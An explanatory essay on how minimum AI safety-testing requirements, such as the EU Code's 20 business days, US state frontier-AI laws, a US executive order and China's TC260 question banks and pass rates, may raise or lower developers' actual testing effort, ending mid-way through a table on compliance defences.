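# How minimum safety-testing requirements for AI systems shape the effort developers actually spend

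## What a minimum can do to testing effort

A minimum safety-testing requirement sets the least testing an AI developer must do on a model before releasing it. This minimum, or floor, can be a number of days, staff, or tests, a sum of money, or a result the developer must reach. Governments and standard-setting groups have begun to write such requirements for AI, hoping that developers who test little will have to test more.

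Testing effort is the time, staff, computing power and skill that a developer spends on finding dangerous capabilities and failures in a model. It is hard to predict how a legal minimum will change that effort. A company that used to test a model for sixty days may keep doing so after a law requires at least twenty, or it may conclude that twenty days is enough for a responsible company. Another company may fill its twenty days with the cheapest tests.

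### What testing involves and what it costs

Researchers typically evaluate a model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Developers' own teams usually work in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association. They first run capability evaluations to find out whether the model could, for example, help someone break into a company's network or build a biological weapon. If it could, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and tests whether they work. These tests include red-teaming, in which people attack the system as an adversary would. External evaluators, who are financially and managerially independent of the developer, may check or extend the work at either stage.

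Much of the labour in testing goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a hacking task at first may succeed with better tools or instructions, some extra training or more tries, so a tester who stops early will understate the danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of a developer that regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities.

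The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much the computing budget alone can affect test results. For *More compute, more capability*, its researchers ran models under different limits on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One simulated cyberattack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task also raised the estimated length of hacking task that one recent model completes 80 percent of the time, from around 40 minutes of human working time to around 4 hours. But on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

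Testing mostly takes time, skilled people and computing power, all of which have other uses inside the company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes a laboratory in which safety research, paying customers and the development of stronger models compete for the same chips. Its reference allocation gives 5 percent of computing power to safety research, of which testing is only a part. Skilled testers are also scarce, and NPR reports one estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Some tests need unusual purchases. The head of one evaluation company told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder hacking benchmark would require buying unpublished software vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

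Outside audits cover a company's safety and security practices more broadly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives very uncertain estimates of their cost: $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit lasting weeks or a few months, and several million dollars a year for the most thorough kind. For a company racing its rivals, the largest cost is probably the delay, since a finished model earns nothing from the public until its release.

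### Inputs, processes and outcomes

An input requirement specifies the resources developers must put into testing, such as days, people or computing power. A process requirement specifies the steps they must take, such as appointing an external evaluator or writing up the results. An outcome requirement specifies what they must show, such as a pass rate or a level of risk below some limit.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, contains input, process and outcome requirements. In its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories promise their evaluation teams adequate staff, computing budgets and time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate in most cases. These are input requirements, and most of them are specified only as "adequate". One process requirement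 is that signatories seek qualified external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. As an outcome requirement, signatories must also determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they put it on the market, though each developer judges this by criteria it has written itself.

A regulator can easily count days of testing, but the count is a poor guide to the quality of the testing. If AISI's results carry over, twenty days on a small token budget could miss what five days on a large one would find. Outcomes are closer to what the public cares about, but a regulator can rely on them only as much as it can rely on the tests. Researchers told NPR that test results often fail to predict how a model will behave in the real world. A developer that must show a low score for hacking ability also has a reason to do a poor job of drawing that ability out.

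### The textbook baseline

In a simple economic model, a developer keeps testing as long as another day of testing is worth more to it than it costs. A day's value is the losses the developer can expect to avoid, such as lawsuits and damage to its reputation. That value falls as testing goes on, because the early days catch the easy problems. The developer stops at the length *t\**, where the next day would cost exactly as much as it is worth.

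Now a law requires at least *F* days of testing. If *F* is longer than *t\**, the developer tests for exactly *F* days, because each day past *t\** costs it more than it gains. If *F* is shorter than *t\**, the developer still stops at *t\**, because the law has changed neither the cost nor the value of a further day. The developer therefore tests for whichever is longer, max(*t\**, *F*). A minimum is binding for a developer that would otherwise have tested for less time. On this account, it makes no difference to other developers.

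The formal version appears in work by Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A party chooses a level of care *x*, which costs *x* and leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Each further unit of care lowers the probability by less than the one before. Society would want the party to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*,

but the party itself minimises

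*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*),

where *q* is the chance that somebody sues after an accident and *y* is the value of the party's assets. It ignores harm that nobody sues over and harm that it could never pay for, so it takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *h* exceeds *y*. If a regulator then adds a uniform standard *s* and leaves liability in place, each party takes whichever is larger, *s* or the care it would have chosen anyway.

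In this model, a party takes more care as the harm it could do increases, but only until that harm equals the value of its assets. A developer whose AI system could do damage worth a hundred times the company would test no longer than an equally wealthy developer whose system could do just enough damage to bankrupt it, which is a strong reason to require a minimum amount of testing.

Choosing the level of the standard is a separate problem, because the regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is and has to set one standard for everybody. With regulation alone, the best uniform standard suits a party of average risk and is too low for the most dangerous. Shavell shows that keeping liability alongside regulation helps, provided liability is not too weak. He also shows that the regulator should then set a lower standard than it otherwise would, since liability will lead the riskier parties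 to exceed it. This advice depends on the riskier parties staying above the standard once it exists. If the standard led them to reduce their effort towards the minimum, lowering it could be a serious mistake.

A ceiling effect occurs when developers who would have tested more than the minimum cut back towards it because it exists. *Legitimacy of Control* (2007), a paper on minimum effort requirements, raises the concern that agents may drop their voluntary effort and "merely meet the requirement". The formula max(*t\**, *F*) cannot produce this effect, so anyone who predicts it needs to propose an additional mechanism.

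Several mechanisms could pull a developer's testing effort towards the required minimum, *F*. One is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their judgement of the right amount towards it, so *F* distorts the developer's estimate of *t\**. Another is satisficing, which means stopping at the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficing developer takes *F* as the standard for good enough. A third is crowding out, in which a rule or payment weakens a person's own willingness to do something. All three depart from the textbook model of a calculating developer, but a compliance defence would affect even that developer. Under such a legal rule, meeting the stated minimum protects a firm from liability or penalties, so every day of testing past *F* is worth less to the firm than before.

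### Five developers under a 20-day minimum

The damage from a ceiling effect depends on its size and on which developers are already above the minimum. The table covers five invented developers, A to E, who would test for 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60 days without a minimum. It shows their testing days after a 20-day minimum is introduced, under three assumptions about how D and E react.

| Developer | No rule | Baseline: D and E do not react | D and E move halfway to the minimum | D and E stop at the minimum |
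|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| **Mean** | **27** | **32** | **26** | **20** |

The minimum makes A and B test for a combined 25 days more than they otherwise would. D and E together test for 60 days more than the minimum requires. If they cut more than 25 of those extra days, or about 42 percent, the mean falls below the 27 days that developers averaged with no rule.

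The level of the minimum changes this break-even point a great deal. A 10-day minimum would add only 5 days, at A, and leave 90 days exposed at C, D and E, so a pull of under 6 percent would cancel the gain. With a 40-day minimum the mean could not fall below 27 however strong the pull, because everyone would be testing for at least 40 days. On this arithmetic, low minimums have the most to fear from a ceiling effect. (A high one has other problems, cost among them.)

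The mean may also be the wrong measure. Suppose E's model carries 60 percent of the total danger and the other four carry 10 percent each. If each developer's days are weighted by its model's danger, the rule does net harm once D and E move about 10 percent of the way down to the 20-day minimum. If A's model carries the 60 percent instead, the rule helps even if every developer tests for exactly 20 days, because the weighted average rises from 16 to 20.

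Theory gives some support to the worry about E. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) models a firm that gathers evidence before launching a product. Under any incentive-compatible liability rule (roughly, one that gives no firm a reason to pose as safer or riskier than it is), firms that privately expect more harm always gather more evidence before launch. Long testing would then signal danger as well as conscientiousness. But a developer may also test briefly because it is careless or has few assets to lose, and in that case A may well be the dangerous one.

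The baseline assumes that early days of testing are worth the most, so the fifteen days A gains should reveal more than the last fifteen that E drops. But in AISI's hacking results, around 8 percent of the tasks in one test suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. The most worrying capabilities may therefore turn up late in testing.

### What is in dispute

Some people expect the minimum to become the normal amount of testing, with careful developers gradually cutting back to it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's safety chapter as "a minimum standard of practice" that may shape expectations worldwide, but it does not predict that developers will cut back. Others expect a minimum to raise effort above the required level, for instance because firms keep a compliance margin, testing more than required to protect themselves if something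 goes wrong.

Another view is that developers will mainly redirect their effort, doing more of what the rule counts and less of what it leaves out. What a rule leaves out can be important. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that a model can do harm during training or while only the company's own staff use it. METR considers testing before release probably necessary but insufficient. A minimum that counts only the days just before release gives no credit for earlier testing.

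Much of this disagreement is about facts, beginning with whether people who choose how much to do will do less when someone imposes a minimum. In a laboratory experiment by Kosfeld and Falk (2006), *The Hidden Costs of Control*, most did less. But Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated parts of the experiment three times and got results that largely conflict with the original.

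Even a solid result about individuals might not hold for firms, which have lawyers, budgets and competitors. One sign to look for among firms is bunching, where an unusual number of them are exactly at a threshold or just past it. Bunching alone is weak evidence, because A, B and C in the example above all end up at exactly 20 days under the harmless baseline. An observer would also need to know whether firms raised or lowered their testing to reach the threshold.

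Whether developers shift their effort to suit the rule depends largely on what the regulator can observe. The regulator can check how long testing lasted, but judging how well a team elicited the model's capabilities takes much of the same scarce skill as doing the testing.

If nearly all developers now test less than the minimum would require, a ceiling effect would reduce testing at very few of them. Outside testers, at least, often get little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. That figure covers one external evaluator and leaves out any testing by OpenAI's own teams. No before-and-after study of an AI testing rule seems to exist yet, so most of the evidence on how decision-makers respond to a minimum has to come from other fields.

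## What current rules and proposals ask for

Few current rules or proposals put a number on testing effort. The European Union's code of practice gives a length of time, but only as an example. China's standards specify numbers of test questions and acceptable answers. Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced models that don't specify how much testing a developer must do. A US executive order includes a figure of thirty days, but that is the maximum length of the government's early access to a model.

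### The EU's twenty business days

The twenty-day figure comes from Appendix 3 to the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The appendix applies to the evaluations in a full risk assessment. Developers who sign the Code promise to complete this assessment at least before they put a model on the market. It must cover four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers add any other risks they identify. They also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, but Appendix 3 does not apply to those.

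Signatories promise to give their evaluation teams time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results competently. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The chapter gives the example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods, but this figure only illustrates the promise to allow adequate time. A developer could therefore argue that ten days was enough for a well-established automated test, and a regulator could argue that an unfamiliar experiment needed sixty.

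Twenty business days may also be less testing than it sounds. The period includes design, debugging and analysis, so the team may be running the model for only part of it. The clause doesn't prohibit separate teams from working on all four risks in the same four weeks. The twenty days are also calendar time, so a team of two testers putting in 40 person-days and a team of ten putting in 200 would both fit the example.

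The chapter gives no numbers for the other resources. Computing budgets must be "adequate", including for long runs, several runs at once and repeats. Staffing must also be adequate, as must engineering support for finding software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The missing number for computing power may matter more than the twenty days, given how much AISI's hacking results changed with the token budget. The chapter is more specific about testers, suggesting a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a record of designing respected evaluations, or three years' work in the field. Testers should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate.

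The most demanding clause on paper requires elicitation to be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. At a minimum, testers must draw out as much from the model as the relevant kind of attacker could, and give it the tools its users are likely to give it. Unlike the fixed figure of twenty days, this standard rises as the field improves. But officials can apply it only if they know where the forefront is, and few people outside the leading developers do.

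Signatories accept that every commitment should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a developer could not satisfy the chapter by filling twenty days with trivial tests. They also accept that scrutiny should be proportionate, so a developer may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out a risk. Applying either principle requires a good deal of judgement.

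The duty to provide adequate time also covers external evaluators, so the twenty-day example applies to outsiders as much as to a developer's own staff. (SecureBio's four business days with Astra would fall well short of it, if OpenAI meant them to satisfy this clause.)

The chapter allows two exemptions from external evaluation. The first is for a model that is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in its design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that add no material risk. A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the full assessment, or if it was already on the market when the chapter came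 out in July 2025. Either way, the developer must know enough about it and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer whose new model clearly outperforms its old ones should rarely qualify, but the developer is the first to judge which gains are minor.

The second exemption is for developers who look for a qualified evaluator but fail to appoint one. They must start the search early, and the chapter's example is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

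The chapter's requirements for documents are firmer and include deadlines that are easy to check. Signatories promise to confirm their safety framework, the document that describes how they manage risk, at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. They then have five business days to give access to it to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules.

### What signing the Code means

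The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission explains that signatories who adhere to the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

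A developer that doesn't sign the Code of Practice still has to meet the AI Act's Article 55 requirements for models with systemic risk. Those requirements have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the rules applied into compliance, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

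No law requires twenty days, so a signatory that gives its team twelve does not automatically break the law. The Commission would have to argue that twelve days was too little for that risk and that method, and that the developer had therefore failed in its duties under the Act. Giving the team twenty days would not guarantee compliance either, since the chapter's opening pages state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET's phrase "minimum standard of practice" describes the chapter's standing in the industry better than the legal force of the twenty-day figure.

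Even so, the example could influence developers, because a compliance officer will find it easier to defend a testing schedule that matches a figure in an approved document. This could lengthen short schedules or shorten long ones. The wording is compatible with both, so evidence is needed to determine which happens.

### American state laws: follow your own plan

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Illinois passed its law in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits that Illinois requires. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also describes a template that the three states share.

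Under that template, a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The Illinois statute applies this duty to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. None of the three laws specifies a number of days, testers or tests, or a pass rate.

Each developer in effect writes its own minimum. In the earlier example, developers A and E would test for five and sixty days if left alone. If each publishes a plan to do that, both comply without changing their behavior. But if E stops at forty days because a rival is about to release a model, it has broken its own framework, while A still complies with five. A law like this can hold a careful developer to its promises under commercial pressure. It does much less to make a careless developer test more, unless publishing a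 thin plan proves embarrassing.

Holding developers to their own safety frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less testing than they expect to do, or to avoid numbers altogether, since a commitment to "appropriate" testing is hard to breach.

Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An auditor could discover that E stopped at forty days. But because the law doesn't specify an amount of testing, the auditor could judge A's five days only against A's own framework.

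Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Even the smallest company that counts as large, with $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the largest first penalty. If delaying a release by several weeks is as costly as developers fear, the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision to cut testing short, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later.

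### Thirty days for the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to those models.

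This access lasts "up to 30 days" and the framework is voluntary, so a developer can give the government three days, or none, and stay within the terms. The order also rules out using this section to create any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The thirty days end when the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners". Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026) notes that public release typically comes after this partner phase, so it can be delayed by more than thirty days. A developer that takes part may have to wait longer than any testing rule would require, without necessarily doing more testing itself.

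The EU's twenty business days and the American order's thirty calendar days both come to about a month, but they apply to different people. The EU figure is the time that a developer's evaluation team, or an outside evaluator, should have for a given risk. The American figure is the maximum time that officials have with the model, and they benchmark its hacking ability. A developer could run all its own tests as well, or let the officials' work replace some of them, since the order does not require it to keep its own testing at any particular level.

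Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would review models up to 30 days before release. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, has called for mandatory testing. A legal duty to test that specified no amount or standard would set a minimum barely above zero, because any test would satisfy it. The effect on testing effort would depend on the amount or standard lawmakers required, and on who checked compliance.

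### China's test questions and pass rates

China's requirements contain far more numbers. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024 for companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. These companies have to file their services with the authorities. Under TC260-003, they must also carry out a safety assessment, or hire someone to do it, and submit a report. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, China's 2023 rules on generative AI already required this assessment, and TC260-003 supplies the standard for it.

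A provider should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk and update it at least once a month. The bank should hold at least 50 questions for each of the 17 types that concern political and other prohibited content and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14 types, such as invasion of privacy or inaccurate medical advice. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can decide which risks the remaining 870 cover.

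The provider then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the model's answers. It repeats this with a keyword search, and again with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. Two further tests use at least 300 questions each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

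The sample sizes and pass rates are requirements ("shall" in the English translation), but the size of the question bank is a recommendation ("should"), so missing it does not affect the overall result. A provider with a bank of 1,200 questions could apparently still report that it fully meets the requirements. A provider that misses a requirement either reports the failure and explains how it will fix it, or shows that another measure is equally effective.

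The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It builds on TC260-003 and also supports the filing process, although the prefix "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard. Its main outcome requirement, a 90 percent pass rate, is in the main text as something that providers "shall" ensure. The number of questions and the refusal rates have a weaker status, in an appendix "for reference". CSET, which published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

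Meeting these numbers may take only modest effort. If checking an answer takes a minute, one person can check 1,000 in about 17 hours. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass.

Providers have some reason to aim above the minimum because test results vary by chance. A model that gives acceptable answers exactly 90 percent of the time would pass a single test of 1,000 questions only about half the time. At 92 percent it would pass about 99 percent of the time, so a provider needs a compliance margin of roughly two points to be confident of passing. But the provider can also get that margin by writing easier questions, because the rules fix how many questions cover each risk and leave their difficulty largely to the provider.

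Most of this testing covers what a chatbot may say, and little covers the dangers that dominate the EU chapter. TC260-003 tells providers to pay close attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological weapons, but it sets no number of tests or pass rate for any of these. A Chinese developer could therefore meet every numerical requirement in the document without measuring how well its model can hack.

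Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the national standard. Companies that help write a minimum are unlikely to choose one they would struggle to meet, so its numbers probably don't constrain the leading firms, though they may constrain smaller ones.

### The numbers compared

Of all these rules, only the EU's example puts a number on how long testers should have with a model before its release.

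| Rule or proposal | Quantity | Number | Legal force | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Time for each evaluation | At least 20 business days, as an example | Voluntary code; the AI Act behind it is binding | Input |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Computing power, staff, engineering | None ("adequate") | As above | Input |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Quality of elicitation | None ("state of the art") | As above | Process |
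| EU Code, Commitment 4 | Acceptable level of risk | The developer's own criteria | As above | Outcome |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Testing in the developer's own framework | None | Binding once the duties take effect | Process |
| SB 315 | Independent compliance audits | One a year from 2028 | Binding | Process |
| US executive order | Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days | Voluntary | Input, by the government |
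| Hassabis's proposal | Review by a standards body | Up to 30 days before release | None | Input |
| TC260-003 | Questions in the main test bank | At least 2,000 | Recommended; part of the filing assessment | Input |
| TC260-003 | Questions sampled in each check | At least 1,000 | Required in the filing assessment | Input |
| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Acceptable answers | At least 90 percent | Required in the filing assessment; main text of a recommended national standard | Outcome |
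| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Refusals, where the model should and should not refuse | At least 95 percent; at most 5 percent | Required in the filing assessment; reference appendix of the national standard | Outcome |

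## The case that the minimum becomes the normal amount

Developer E, in the earlier example, would test for sixty days without a legal minimum. Four mechanisms could lead it to cut back once the law requires only twenty: anchoring, satisficing, crowding out, and the loss of legal and budgetary reasons to keep testing. Few writers have made this argument about AI rules, so most of it draws on psychology, economics and tort law.

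### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little.

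A planner at an AI company is in a similar position. They have to schedule a testing period, often before anyone knows how the model will behave, and they have no record of how long testing should take. They start with the official minimum of twenty days. They add a week because the model is better at biology than the last one, and another because an outside laboratory is slow. They stop adding time when the total looks defensible. If they had started with no number, or with sixty days, they might have chosen a much longer period.

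For a developer above the minimum, this can be written as

*t* = (1 − *w*)*t\** + *wF*,

where *t\** is the testing time it would have chosen without the rule, *F* is the minimum, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the planner unwittingly gives to the official number. If *w* is 0, the developer behaves as in the textbook baseline. If *w* is 0.5, D and E move halfway to the minimum, as in one column of the earlier table.

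Anchoring adds no testing among developers who would otherwise fall below a binding minimum, because the law already requires them to reach it. A has to go from five days to twenty with or without anchoring. Anchoring to a mandatory number can therefore only reduce testing, by drawing down developers who would have done more than the minimum. A number that is only an example, like the EU Code's twenty days, would pull developers towards it from both directions. The five developers' mean would then be 27 − 7*w*, which is lower than the 27 days they average on their own for any *w* above 0. An example of forty days would raise the mean.

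Even the experts whom large AI developers employ may be swayed by a number in a document. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, tested for a similar effect in estate agents. The agents toured a real house and received a packet of information about it, in which the researchers varied the list price. For every extra dollar on the list price, the agents' average valuation rose by about 41 cents. The average valuation by business students, who had no experience of selling houses, rose by about 48 cents. Most of the agents did not name the list price among their main considerations.

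If D and E gave the official number the same weight of 0.41, they would test for about 32 and 44 days, and the five-developer mean would be almost the same as with no rule. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *w* for AI testing, and a list price carries some real information about a house. But the study makes it hard to dismiss anchoring just because the planners are professionals. A safety team also has less chance than an estate agent to correct a bad habit, because agents find out what houses sell for, while a team that stops at forty days rarely finds out what the next twenty would have uncovered.

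A better reply to the anchoring argument is that E has its own anchors. If it tested its last three models for sixty days each, a planner will probably start from sixty and give little weight to the official figure. New developers with no testing history are the most likely to rely on that figure, and some of them would otherwise have tested less than the minimum. In addition, most anchoring studies look at individuals making a single judgement, whereas a testing schedule goes through several people, some of whom will argue for more time.

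But even a weak anchor could matter over several releases. Suppose E bases each plan on the previous one and gives the official number a weight of only 0.1. Its testing time would fall from 60 days to 56, then to about 52, and after five releases to about 44. Each cut would be small enough to go unnoticed. The decline depends on the company forgetting why it used to take 60 days, and a serious problem found on day 50 would probably stop it.

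This response may be partly justified. A planner might reasonably think that the regulator consulted people who know about testing, and so treat the number as advice. An official minimum may well carry information, unlike the wheel of fortune's number, which had no connection to Africa. Even so, "at least 20 days" is evidence about the lower end of the acceptable range, and a careful reader would not take it as an estimate of the best amount.

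### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that people usually can't work out the best option, although economic models assume they do. They look at options in turn and take the first one that reaches their "aspiration level", the level they regard as satisfactory. In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), he called this satisficing and illustrated it with an imaginary animal searching for food. The animal needs only a simple way of finding enough to survive, rather than the best route to the most food.

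Safety testing is prone to this kind of behaviour because it has no natural end. If a team finds nothing in its fourth week, the model may be safe, or the team may not have thought of the right attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that frontier AI has no standard, so developers decide for themselves how much safety assurance is enough. The EU Code came later, but its term "adequate" still leaves much of that decision to developers.

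Without a legal minimum, a team has to decide for itself when to stop testing. It might stop after ten days in a row with no serious new finding. Under that rule, an easy model might take thirty days and a troublesome one ninety, which would give E its average of sixty. Once the law sets a minimum of twenty days, the team has a stopping point that anyone can check against a calendar. If the team adopts it, both models get twenty days. The easy model loses ten days of testing and the troublesome one loses seventy, a difference that an average across models would hide. Satisficing therefore does the most damage where testers were still finding problems.

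The mechanism depends on the team taking the legal minimum as its aspiration level, which Simon's theory doesn't require. In his account, aspiration levels rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A developer that could easily complete twenty days might therefore come to expect more of itself. A rival's published test report or the developer's own last release could also set the level.

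Satisficing with a simple stopping rule is sensible when nobody at the company can calculate *t\**, which would require knowing the chance that undiscovered problems remain and how much damage they would do. But a number of days is a poor stopping rule, because it doesn't depend on what the tests have found. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers a different kind, in which safety engineers put a probability on a safety claim and use it to judge when they can stop further work. The required confidence would rise with the danger of the system, and for the most dangerous systems it may be clear that maximum effort is always necessary.

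### Crowding out

Some testers do more than their contracts require because they feel responsible for the result. A red-teamer who has finished the planned attacks may spend the evening trying one more idea, because they would feel terrible if someone else found a flaw they had missed after release.

A legal minimum could weaken this motive in several steps. The company's lawyers turn the requirement into a checklist, and managers start asking whether it is complete. The testers gradually learn that someone else has decided how much testing is enough. A problem they miss now looks like a fault in the rule as well as their own failure. They still care about safety, but spending an extra evening on testing feels less like their job. Kosfeld and Falk's contested laboratory experiment gives this account some support.

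*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to stating this worry about AI rules. It compares high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to follow a set evaluation protocol. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and "lead to a box-ticking attitude". The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, under close oversight, and probably moving towards rules over time. Its argument is about regulatory design in general, and it does not predict that developers will cut their testing to the stated minimum.

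Crowding out would look different from anchoring. An anchored developer moves towards *F*, so a higher *F* would do less harm. If staff lose some of their motivation, the developer's *t\** falls, perhaps from sixty days to fifty, whether the minimum is ten days or twenty. Alternatively, the number of days might not change at all. If the red-teamer goes home on time, the company still records sixty days of testing, but the work is less imaginative, and counting days would not reveal the loss.

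It is unclear how much of a developer's testing depends on this sort of motive. Companies also test because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and a minimum doesn't reduce those fears unless meeting it offers some protection. A law could also strengthen the motive if staff see it as a sign that society takes their work seriously. The argument that a minimum crowds out this motive is probably strongest for the quality of testing in teams that already care a great deal, and weakest for release dates, which executives set.

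### Protection from blame

Even a perfectly rational company might cut its testing if the law rewarded it for meeting the minimum but not for exceeding it.

How much the law rewards compliance varies. Under a full compliance defence, a company that has met the standard wins the case. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a compliant company took due care until the other side produces evidence that it did not. Where compliance is only evidence of care, the jury weighs it with everything else. According to Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance*, American courts have traditionally taken this last approach in product-liability cases about defective designs. Breaking a safety standard usually counts as negligence in itself, but meeting one does not prove that a product was safe.

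Some states give even less weight to compliance. In *Malcolm v. Evenflo Co* (2009), a case about a baby who died in an infant car seat, Evenflo wanted the jury to hear that the seat met the minimum federal crash-test standard. Montana's Supreme Court held that such evidence was generally inadmissible on whether the design was defective. It upheld the parents' compensation but overturned the punitive damages, because compliance was relevant to whether the company deserved punishment. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court also kept compliance evidence out of product-liability cases (Mundy, 2023), though Wittlin describes this as a minority position.

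Whether a court defers to a standard depends partly on what the regulator was trying to decide. Geistfeld argues in the *Iowa Law Review* that the key question is whether a regulation rests on a policy decision relevant to the claim. If a regulator had weighed the drawbacks of delay against the risk of harm and concluded that twenty days was the right amount of testing, a developer could argue that a court should not second-guess that choice. The argument is much weaker if the regulator only meant to rule out the worst behaviour, as the word "minimum" suggests.

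The difference between these legal positions could change how long a developer tests by many days. Suppose E worries only about lawsuits, and every 14 days of testing halves the chance that a dangerous fault remains. The value to E of another day of testing then also halves every 14 days, and it equals the cost of that day at day 60.

| What meeting the 20-day minimum does for E in court | When E stops testing |
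|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 60 |
| Cuts its chance of losing by a fifth | About day 55 |
| Cuts its chance of losing by half | Day 46 |
| Guarantees that it wins | Day 20 |

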